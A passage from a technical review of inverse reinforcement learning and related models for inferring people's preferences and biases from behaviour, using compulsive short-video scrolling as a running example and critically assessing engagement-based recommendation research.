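The state *x* records whether the video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The six possible actions combine a high or low number of comments with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes. The second condition requires that people could not have gained overall by swapping the ways they paid attention in different situations, such as music videos and news videos.

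Ten of YouTube's 18 video categories, containing 90 per cent of the videos, passed the test, and the other eight came close. When Hoiles and colleagues dropped the attention cost, and with it the second condition, all 18 categories passed, but the mean squared error of the predictions rose from 2.45 to 3.85. Any policy is optimal for some reward, so passing a test is informative only if the behaviour could have failed it. Here the attention cost made the test harder to pass and the predictions more accurate, which is good evidence for including it in the reward.

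The headline figure of 83 per cent predictive accuracy is less impressive. The estimated utilities correctly predicted whether a category would get a high or low number of comments at a given level of popularity in 15 out of 18 cases. A simple rule that popular videos get many comments and unpopular ones get few would have been right in 16. The estimated utilities predicted the exact action in only five cases.

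Hoiles and colleagues conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But each "agent" in the model is a group of users, and a video with more viewers usually gets more comments whatever the viewers prefer. The paper's curve for comments against views implies about 1.0 comment per 100 views for a video with 1,000 views, and about 0.6 for one with 100,000. The average viewer is therefore less likely to comment on the more popular video, so a utility that rationalises the group's behaviour may not describe any of its members.

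Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled individuals instead, using 5.9 million interactions by 662 Reddit users. They inferred a reward for each user with a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL, but compared the resulting policies rather than the rewards. The policies fell into five types, including 124 "Disagreers", who often post disagreeing replies and rarely wait for an answer. Comparing policies is a cautious choice because it can show that football fans and video-game fans behave alike without requiring a claim about what they enjoy, such as whether the Disagreers like disagreeing.

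### Inferring satisfaction from clicks

In *MTRec*, Zhao et al. (2025) make the more ambitious claim that IRL can uncover how satisfied people are. Their motivating example is someone who clicks on a news story because of its headline and feels uncomfortable after reading it. A system trained on clicks would count this as a success. Zhao et al. call the private satisfaction that follows an action "mental reward", and assume that people act to maximise its total over time.

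In their model, the state consists of the person's history and the item on the screen, and the person responds either positively or negatively. The method, called quantile regression inverse Q-learning, starts by fitting a value Q to each response so that the responses people actually gave come out as likely under the Boltzmann rule. It then recovers the reward by subtracting the part of the value that comes from the future:

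r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[ln Σ exp Q(s′,a′)]

This is the soft Bellman equation run backwards, so for the scroller it gives the same reward as maximum causal entropy IRL, about 0.125.

The "quantile" part of the method allows for satisfaction that varies unpredictably. For each state and response, the network produces ten values instead of one. Training penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally, in a different proportion for each output, so that the ten values spread across the range of likely outcomes. Their average serves as Q. Because the choice rule uses only this average, it is unclear how one could infer the true spread from a log of choices.

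The recommendation system then learns from both the original clicks and the inferred mental rewards. *MTRec* reports tests with eight existing recommendation models on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. Ranking improved only slightly. For one widely used model on the books data, the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one rose from 0.865 to 0.873. A second score, meant to approximate performance with live users, rose much more, from 2.13 to 3.22, but ordinary inverse Q-learning, without the quantiles, reached 3.17. This score favours models that assign a high probability to long user histories, so it is close to a measure of engagement.

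The next test used Virtual Taobao, a simulated shopping site. Adding the mental rewards raised the click rate of one reinforcement-learning system from 0.54 to 0.68 and another's from 0.71 to 0.91. But the researchers had trained the reward model on 100,000 simulated sessions chosen for having click rates above 0.5, so the increase is not surprising.

*MTRec* acknowledges that nobody has true mental rewards to compare with the estimates, and offers two indirect checks. Inferred rewards declined over the first ten steps, as they would if people were getting tired. Many of people's actual responses also had low inferred rewards, which the paper interprets as a mismatch between actions and real preferences. But a low reward can occur without such a mismatch. The scroller's reward of 0.125 is small because most of the value of continuing lies in future videos, and the model treats the scroller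 as choosing well.

### Success measured in viewing time

The most realistic test ran for seven days on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. The system with mental rewards increased average viewing time by about 7 per cent compared with the platform's baseline. *MTRec* presents this as evidence of better recommendations and more engaged users. But the method was meant to infer what people really prefer, not just what they engage with. Clicks and viewing time both measure engagement, and both will be high for someone who can't stop scrolling.

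Using engagement in this way is normal in the industry. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that rewards a recommendation for what the user does afterwards. The reward therefore reflects more than the immediate click, but the system still calculates it from engagement logs.

*MTRec* has a good reply to the charge of circularity. The baseline system had learned from clicks, not viewing time, and the mental reward model can be trained on the same click data. If it was, viewing time was a partly independent check. People watched for longer with the new system, which suggests that it found videos they still wanted to watch after clicking on them. If it had only become better at choosing misleading headlines, it would have won more clicks from people who then left quickly.

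This reply works for the misleading headline because the disappointment affects later choices. *MTRec* assumes that someone who dislikes a story will lose interest in the topic and click on fewer stories like it, and an observer can learn from that change. But the person who regrets their two hours only at bedtime may open the app again the next evening and behave exactly as before. The log would then show no sign of their regret, and because the method treats the user's policy as an expert's, it would count their return as a sign of satisfaction.

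A 7 per cent increase is more than eight extra minutes an evening for someone who already watches for two hours. The extra time might have gone to better videos, or the feed might have become harder to leave. *MTRec* proposes large studies with human participants as the next step, and asking people about their evenings would provide information that more click data could not.

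## Treating the behaviour as the work of a biased planner

A person who regrets scrolling every night but keeps doing it may be a poor planner who errs in the same direction each time. An observer who knew the direction and size of the error could correct for it, as a sailor corrects for a compass that always points ten degrees too far east.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the smoking as roughly optimal may predict the next cigarette well and still get the smoker's values wrong. Evans and colleagues instead build the bias into the model of the planner, then infer the bias and the reward together.

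### A preference that reverses

The best-known bias of this kind is hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*), rather than shrinking it by the same factor γ at every step. The reward's value drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. (This *k* is not the reinforcement coefficient in the addiction equation.)

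If *k* = 1 and *d* is in days, a payment of $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 they change their mind and take the $100. A constant γ cannot produce this reversal, because the $110 is then worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100, however distant they both are.

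The same reversal could produce the scroller's log. Suppose a late-night video gives the person 3.2 at once and leads to tiredness worth −9 eight hours later, with *k* = 1 and *d* in hours. When they choose, the video is worth 3.2 − 9/9 = 2.2, so with β = 1 they continue nine times out of ten. Twelve hours earlier, it was worth 3.2/13 − 9/21 ≈ −0.18, so they planned not to watch it. With no discounting, it is worth −5.8.

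Even an observer who knows the bias exactly can't recover these numbers from the log. The observer can infer only that *v* − *c*/9 = 2.2, where *v* is the immediate pleasure and *c* the later harm. If *c* = 0, the person enjoys the feed and loses nothing by watching. If *c* is above about 2.5, each video does them more harm than good. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs choices at other delays, such as plans the person made that morning. Saying that a video does more harm than good also assumes that tomorrow's tiredness counts in full. Evans and colleagues make the same normative assumption when they treat undiscounted utilities as the person's preferences.

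### Inferring the bias and the preference together

Evans and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she goes in. This is a poor route even for someone who wants a donut, because another branch of the shop is closer to her starting point. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café.

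Both are hyperbolic discounters with similar preferences. In the model, each action's expected utility is

EU(*s*, *a*, *d*) = U(*s*, *a*)/(1 + *kd*) + E[EU(*s′*, *a′*, *d* + 1)]

and the Boltzmann rule converts these utilities into choices. Alice and Beth differ in how they predict their own next action, *a′*. Alice is "naive" and expects her later self to keep today's discounts. Beth is "sophisticated" and knows that the delay will reset to zero at each step, so the donuts will be tempting when she is next to them.

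The observer sees only the path, which could have come from many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planner. The algorithm gives these combinations equal weight at the start, calculates how likely each was to produce the path, and reweights them accordingly. This leaves two main explanations for Alice's path, that she chooses very erratically or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut shop, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the donuts. If a perfectly rational diner had gone straight to the café, the observer would have learned only that the diner valued it more than the donut shop.

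A false belief could also explain Beth's path. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been heading there not knowing it was closed, and her path is then little evidence about temptation. In another test, a simulated diner chose the donut shop in two episodes and the café in a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

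Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same paths. When 120 people had already seen the diner choose the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Without that background, people who wrote their own explanations more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the model also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency.

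In the three-episode test, 27 of 50 people (54 per cent) thought that the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 0.59, but it is indistinguishable from an even split. The result shows that people don't simply assume that whatever someone chooses most often is what they like best. But it can't confirm that the inference is correct, because the judges didn't know the diner's real preferences either. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

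### False beliefs about how the world works

Reddy and colleagues put the error in the person's beliefs about what their actions do, and estimate those beliefs before inferring any unknown reward. The observer first watches the person attempt tasks with known rewards. The algorithm then looks for transition probabilities T̂ that would make the person's actions likely under the Boltzmann rule, with

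Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ T̂(*s′*|*s*, *a*)[R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γV(*s′*)]

This is the soft Bellman equation with the believed probabilities in place of the real ones. On a new task, the observer holds T̂ fixed and infers the reward.

Many sets of beliefs fit the same actions equally well. With only one known task, for example, the belief that every action leads straight to the goal explains any behaviour, because a person who held it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Reddy and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by using several tasks with different goals, and sometimes by also assuming that people's beliefs about the effects of actions are close to the real effects.

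In one simulation, someone navigates a 7 by 7 grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL assumed the person knew what each button did, and it learned the wrong reward. Estimating the person's beliefs about the buttons first, then applying the same IRL method, produced accurate rewards. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues relate this to Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical result on inferring rationality and reward together.

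Their study with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The 12 players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the beliefs that best fit their play were those of someone expecting a slower game. A program then replaced each player's inputs with actions that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully much more often with this help. Their average agreement, on a seven-point scale, that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

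The improvement shows that the fitted beliefs were useful, but players may not have held them. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly could also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real rules but plan with a simplified version. In the human study, they also inferred where players wanted to move next, not an unknown reward. Applying the method to scrolling would require sessions with a known aim, such as finding a recipe. An observer could measure how badly the person misjudges the time those sessions take, then assume that they misjudge time in the same way during an aimless evening.

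### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

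Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Any reward can fit any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, so they needed further assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also requires some tasks with known rewards, from which it learns the planner. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal, so it starts from a network trained to copy an optimal planner and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

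The simulated people navigated 14 by 14 grids in which seven squares gave or took away reward. They included six kinds of planner: optimal, naive hyperbolic, sophisticated hyperbolic, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each kind had a consistent version and a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. Every algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

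| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal | Noisy optimal | Naive | Noisy naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Learn planner, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Assume Boltzmann planner | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Assume optimal planner | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Assume optimal planner, exact calculation | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 96.1 | 47.7 |
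| Learn planner, no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The first four methods and the last use a neural network that only approximates planning. Among these five, the methods that learned the bias did better on average than those that assumed one. But an exact optimal planner did better than either learning algorithm for all six consistent demonstrators, including the biased ones. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation hurts performance more than learning the bias helps. That is true for consistent demonstrators, but the exact planner failed badly with most of the noisy ones, and its average was well below both learning algorithms' averages.

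The last row of the table, which matters most for the scroller, shows that joint learning recovered almost none of the true reward without the assumption that people are close to optimal. Yet this version was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions in new mazes, with 72.4 per cent correct, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. This is probably because the network could store information about the person's goals in the planner, leaving a "reward" that meant nothing outside that network. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a model has separated what someone wants from how they plan.

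### Attention that misses what matters

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model people who plan well but leave things out of the plan. At the start of a journey, a simulated driver chooses a "construal", the set of objects to pay attention to, and then acts as if nothing else existed. The probability of construal *C* is proportional to

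exp[V(*s*, π_C) − |*C*| + H_λ(*s*, *C*)]

V(*s*, π_C) measures how well the resulting plan works in the real world, |*C*| is the number of objects the planner must keep in mind, and H_λ is a habit of noticing or ignoring particular kinds of object. The observer considers every possible construal and looks for the habits λ that make the recorded journeys most likely.

DrivingWorld is a simple grid in which reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, hitting a traffic cone brings a penalty of 10 and hitting a parked car brings a penalty of 100. Ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways on it with probability 0.4. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and recorded 125 journeys by each. The method recovered habits around cones and ice well, but was less accurate for parked cars. Ignoring a parked car is so dangerous that drivers tend to notice it whatever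 their habits, so their behaviour reveals little about their habits around parked cars.

They then applied ordinary IRL to 100 journeys by a driver who tends to overlook ice. The IRL model included the true rewards for cones, cars and the goal, but assumed that the driver saw everything. It could therefore explain driving over ice only by adding a bonus for doing so, along with noise and a different discount factor. Even with this invented bonus, it didn't reproduce the behaviour. The driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, whereas the fitted model mostly crossed the first, avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal.

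This is good evidence that a plausible extra motive can't always replace a bias as an explanation of behaviour. But the test allowed the reward to vary in only a few ways. A separate reward for every action on every square could match any set of action probabilities, although it would be a strange account of what a driver wants.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested the method in ten traffic scenes from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers with different habits of attending to other vehicles, and reliably recovered each driver's habits from about 12 minutes of driving. The surrounding traffic followed recorded human journeys, but the researchers did not infer the habits of any human driver. The method also assumes that the observer knows the true reward, so it can measure someone's inattention to the clock only after somebody has decided how much that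 person values sleep.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models uneven attention when the reward is unknown. An observer collects some ordinary demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to features that those demonstrations left unclear and collects more. The model gives each set its own rationality coefficient for each feature, but assumes that both sets reflect the same reward. If someone behaves differently after a reminder, the model can attribute the change to attention rather than to a different preference.

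### Foresight that varies with the situation

People may also notice everything but look only a short way ahead. In the earlier example of accumulating tiredness, one video did 2.37 of discounted harm in total. Someone who looks three videos ahead counts 1.11 of this, and someone who looks ten ahead counts 2.08. If the gap behind their choices is 2.20 in each case, the video's net benefit after all the harm is 0.94 for the first person and 1.91 for the second. The observer's answer therefore depends on how far ahead the person looks, which the log doesn't record.

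*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers how far ahead people plan, allowing this to change from moment to moment. The method builds on adversarial IRL, which trains a policy to imitate people while a second network learns to distinguish the imitation from human behaviour and supplies the reward. It trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Another network then sets each policy's weight in each state.

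The experiments used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, with some maps and traffic scenarios held out for testing. The method's top prediction matched the person's action in 64.7 per cent of crossing decisions and 71.8 per cent of highway decisions, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for standard adversarial IRL. A version that kept the mixture of horizons fixed within each episode scored 61.7 and 67.5 per cent. Limited foresight therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and letting the mixture vary within an episode adds three to four percentage points.

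Behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, still predicted better, with 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. Predicting less well doesn't count against a method meant to explain behaviour, but prediction alone can't justify its explanation. In these tasks, the new planner's better model of foresight mainly improved the account of how people act and changed the inferred rewards little. Their correlation with the rewards from standard adversarial IRL was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, close to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method.

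Kim and colleagues looked for independent support in questionnaires. People whose inferred foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety (correlation −0.295), but the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task score. More impulsive people changed their inferred foresight more when a vehicle was near, but this correlation was significant only for the highway, not the crossing, and the highway measure was poorly reproducible between training runs. The results are encouraging as a first check, but too weak to establish that the model measures real foresight.

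### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that the person's way of choosing is fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still exploring, such as a viewer who tries several genres before finding that they like thrillers. The viewer learns from the reward of each choice, but the observer sees only the choices.

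Their first model is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the total reward lost by not always taking the best action, and it must grow more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average loss approaches zero. An observer can identify the best action almost as well as the learner does by guessing the learner's most recent action. In general, the observer can't infer anything more. A learner who always picks the first option may prefer it or, like the scroller who always continues, may be indifferent, and no algorithm can determine which, however many choices it observes.

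The other model is a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule and whose reward estimates become accurate over time. The occasional choice of a worse option is useful because the observer can infer from its frequency how much worse the person thinks it is. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each action and takes logarithms, which for the scroller again gives a gap of 2.20. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the learner improves quickly enough, the observer's total error over *T* choices grows roughly as √*T*, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The bound is looser when some actions are rare, and the paper contains no experiments.

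The totals of 90 continuations and 10 stops can hide this kind of learning. If the person continued 49 times in the first 50 choices and 41 times in the last 50, the gap fell from 3.89 to 1.52. They may be discovering that they enjoy the feed less than they expected. But the guarantee applies only to people whose estimates converge on the truth, which excludes someone who forgets last night's regret each time they open the app.

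### Whether a bias model can explain away any preference

Critics can object that an observer with enough freedom to choose the bias can attribute any preference to anybody. If the scroller says they love the feed, the observer can reply that they are a hyperbolic discounter who underestimates tomorrow's tiredness. The same method would let a government or a company dismiss choices it disliked as mistakes. The objection is practical as well as philosophical, since Shah and colleagues' unconstrained network predicted people's actions accurately while learning almost nothing about their rewards.

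Supporters of bias models can fairly reply that assuming a specific bias rules out some explanations of behaviour. In the restaurant study, no discount rate could explain Beth's detour if she placed a low value on the café, because she would have gone to the nearest donut shop. A sophisticated discounter will also go out of their way to avoid temptation, which someone who just likes donuts has no reason to do. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) propose making such restrictions explicit by dividing the planner's parameters into those the observer fixes by assumption and those the observer infers from behaviour. This compromise between assuming perfect rationality and assuming nothing lets critics see which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

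Within those restrictions, the observer can report every explanation that still fits. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing a repeated game with a partner. A low contribution might reflect little concern for the partner, limited planning or heavy discounting of future benefits, so the method estimates preferences and decision-making flaws together. Reporting every explanation that fits avoids false confidence, but it cannot add information that the choices lack.

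Observing people in new situations can provide information that more of the same behaviour cannot. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) calculate in advance how much a planning task should reduce uncertainty about a person's planning horizon and memory. In simulations, some tasks exposed differences in these traits and others left them ambiguous, and no task was best for every purpose. By this measure, observing more late-night choices would not help distinguish an enthusiast from a hyperbolic discounter if both continue 90 per cent of the time. A morning offer to lock the app that evening would be more informative, because only the discounter would want to accept.

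Another way to limit the flexibility is to measure the bias in another setting, such as choices between sums of money, and apply the estimate to the app. This assumes that people plan the same way in both settings. Shah and colleagues call even their milder version of that assumption strong, because people probably have different biases for different tasks. Kim and colleagues note that traits estimated from laboratory tasks often correlate weakly with questionnaires and change between sessions. A discount rate from a money experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how the same person chooses when using the app at midnight.

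## Compulsive scrolling as impulse overriding a considered preference

A hyperbolic discounter still weighs each video against the tiredness it will cause, but gives the tiredness too little weight. A scroller may also not weigh the two at all, because the next video starts before they have thought about whether to watch it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this kind of behaviour in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, and compare the scroller to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, even though the guest may want it taken away.

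Like the host, the platform in the model has good intentions. It tries to make its users as happy as possible, but it can observe only how long they stay. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out commercial motives to show that a platform can make people worse off simply by assuming that they do what they want.

### Two systems and one session

The model divides the person into two decision-makers. One of them, System 2, plans ahead and decides whether to open the app. Each item is worth *v* to System 2 on average while it can still benefit from more. After each item, it can still benefit with probability *q*; otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. Viewing any item also means giving up *W*, the value of what the person could have been doing instead.

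System 1 is impulsive and reacts first. Each item appeals to it with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If an item appeals to system 1, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 decides whether to leave if the item doesn't appeal to system 1.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. The person can then leave at once if the last item did not appeal to system 1. If it did, they watch another, and the same thing may happen again. The average number of extra items is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*), and each of them costs *W*. Adding the two phases gives

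expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = max { (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*), 0 }

Utility can't fall below zero because system 2 predicts that system 1 will be tempted, and stays away if a visit would do more harm than good. Beth did the same when she walked the long way round to avoid the donut shop.

This model, unlike random error, can explain why someone usually chooses the worse of two options. After each item, a person who has had enough would rather stop, but if *p* = 0.8 they continue four times out of five.

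### Equal sessions, unequal benefits

Suppose *W* = 1 and *v* = 2, so each wanted item brings a net gain of 1 and each unwanted item a loss of 1.

| *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Mean session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

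The scroller who continues 90 times and stops 10 times watches an average of ten videos per session. This average fits both the first row, where they want every video, and the second, where they want half of them and would be just as well off never opening the app. The two people who average 14 items also look the same to the platform, although one gains more than twice as much as the other.

Rearranging the formula shows why. For anyone who visits, expected utility equals *v*/(1 − *q*) minus *W* times the mean session length. The platform can measure session length, but that gives it only the subtracted term. The first term, the benefit of the visit, depends on how much of the session the person wanted.

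The last row shows the effect of a platform making its content increasingly moreish. With *q* fixed at 0.9, raising *p* from 0 to 10/11 lengthens the mean session from 10 items to 20 and lowers utility from 10 to zero. Above 10/11, system 2 chooses not to open the app, and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only *p* varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. They connect this result to people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts. Becker and Murphy's rational addicts also quit abruptly, but without any conflict between two systems.

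### What the full distribution of sessions could reveal

A platform has more than an average, since it records the length of every session. The model implies that the probability of a session of exactly *t* items is

P(*T* = *t*) = (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)(*q*ᵗ − *p*ᵗ)/(*q* − *p*)

whenever *p* and *q* differ. This does separate the two people who average 14 items. The one who wants every item has a constant 7.1 per cent chance of stopping after each. The one with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 stops after the first item only 2 per cent of the time, because system 2 must have had enough and system 1 must also lose interest. Their chance of stopping then rises towards 10 per cent as the session goes on. In 1,000 sessions, the platform would expect about 71 one-item sessions from the first person and 20 from the second. The scroller's log of ten sessions is much too short to show the difference.

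However, swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the formula's result. Someone with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9 has the same distribution of session lengths as someone with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8. If *v* = 3, the first person gets a utility of 1 from each visit and the second gets 16. With unlimited data on session length, an observer could recover both numbers but couldn't tell which one describes the impulse.

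If the platform knew the value of the content, *v*, it could sometimes tell the two people apart. If *v* = 2, the person with the stronger impulse would expect a utility of −4 and would never open the app, so a voluntary visit rules them out. But *v* is one of the things the platform is trying to infer.

The platform could also distinguish wanted from unwanted items under a different assumption about boredom. If each item's value to system 2 shrinks at a constant rate, system 2 wants to leave after a fixed number of items. No session then ends before that point, and the stopping rate afterwards determines *p*. But this works only because the platform has assumed that considered wanting ends at a fixed point and impulse ends at random. Real logs also mix free evenings with busy ones, which produces more short sessions and more long ones and could hide the rising stopping rate that the original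 model predicts.

### When engagement and utility rise together

Engagement can be a good guide. If a platform improves its content so that *v* and *q* both increase while *p* stays at zero, people stay longer and benefit more. Whether longer use brings more benefit depends on which combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* the available content allows, a set that Kleinberg and colleagues call the "content manifold". A platform moves around this manifold, which it can't see, by adjusting visible features such as topic or length.

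Content that is more moreish is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* = 2 + *p*, with *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9 as before. Utility rises from 10 at *p* = 0 to a maximum of about 14.7 at *p* ≈ 0.68, where the mean session is 12.2 items. Beyond that point utility falls while engagement keeps growing, and at *p* ≈ 0.95 sessions average 29.5 items and utility is zero. A platform that tested small changes in *p* near 0 would find that engagement and satisfaction increase together, and might wrongly conclude that they always do.

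Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's considered interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen without any impulse. A good tutorial with *q* = 0.5 and *v* = 4 takes two items on average and gives a utility of 6. A padded series with *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.5 gives a utility of only 5 but takes ten items, so a platform that maximises engagement picks it over the tutorial.

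They also show when engagement is safe to use. If *p* never exceeds some small number *a*, and every item's value is within *b* of a typical value *v*₀, then choosing the most engaging content costs the user at most

2*b* × (mean session under the best content) + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*)

With *a* and *b* both 0.05, *v*₀ = 2 and a best session of ten items, the loss is at most about 1.1 out of a utility of roughly 10. This guarantee is useful for a platform that already knows its content is harmless, but for short videos that start automatically, it is uncertain whether *p* is low.

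The app's design also affects *p*. When people choose from several thumbnails, any one of them can appeal to system 1. If each does so independently with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of five does is 0.83. More options also let system 2 find something better, so the best number depends on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement usually leads to too many options, but they also construct a case where it leads to too few.

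### Interrupting the impulse

The paper contains no data from real users, but the model predicts that interruptions help most where impulse is strongest. Suppose every tenth item is a reminder to stop, which has no value or appeal of its own and doesn't use up the person's interest. With *v* = 2, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.9, the reminders shorten the mean session from 19 items to about 15 and raise utility from 1 to 4.6. For someone with *p* = 0, they lower utility from 10 to 8.9.

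*Can't Stop* (2026) compared three ways of interrupting short-video users. People with low self-control benefited most from a pop-up message to stop scrolling, while those with more self-control depended less on any of the three. The pop-up got people to leave fastest, but it quickly lost its effect on those who ignored it.

*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 84 people watched short videos that were periodically interrupted by their live camera image, a selfie, their name or a black screen. Cues about the self disrupted mindless viewing and helped people stop voluntarily. This fits the idea that people sometimes keep watching because they haven't considered stopping. But unexpectedly seeing one's own face can also be unpleasant, and a person who was enjoying the videos might stop to avoid it. Watching fewer videos after an interruption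 is therefore evidence of impulse only if the interruption doesn't make watching less enjoyable.

### Reward learning and habit

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism in posting, where likes are a visible reward. In 2021, Lindström and colleagues analysed over one million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three specialist forums. They used a model of how a rat adjusts its lever-pressing to the supply of food. Like the rats, people responded faster when rewards were more frequent. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 per cent shorter when the recent rate of likes was high. An online experiment with 176 participants confirmed that likes can cause this change.

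Reward learning alone doesn't produce a conflict between impulse and considered preference, because someone who likes approval has good reason to post more when they get more of it. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) added a habit component in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*. This component repeats the person's recent average gap between posts, regardless of how many likes they get, and a "habit weight" sets how much it contributes. They fitted seven models to data from 2,696 Twitter users, split into an exploratory sample and a preregistered confirmatory one. Models that combined reward learning and habit fitted best in both samples, and better than the model from 2021.

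Turner and colleagues also checked whether each model could reproduce people's tendency to post again sooner after getting more likes than they expected. Only models with reward learning could, and even in the winning hybrid the effect was only about a third as strong as in the real data (a standardised coefficient of −0.011 compared with −0.031). Both components therefore help to predict posting, but the model may not have the balance between them right.

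More frequent posters had higher habit weights, which is consistent with the view that heavy use is partly automatic. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation that tracked 400 Twitter users for two weeks, likewise found that very frequent posters kept posting regardless of the response. But Turner and colleagues found no relationship between how often people post and how quickly they learn from likes overall, or between habit weight and wellbeing. Their questionnaire measured general happiness, so it could easily have missed regret about time spent on Twitter.

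A more basic problem is that the habit component measures only consistency. A journalist who posts every morning because the job requires it and someone who does so without thinking would both get a high habit weight, and neither responds much to likes. A researcher would have to know the second person's goals to say that habit overrides them.

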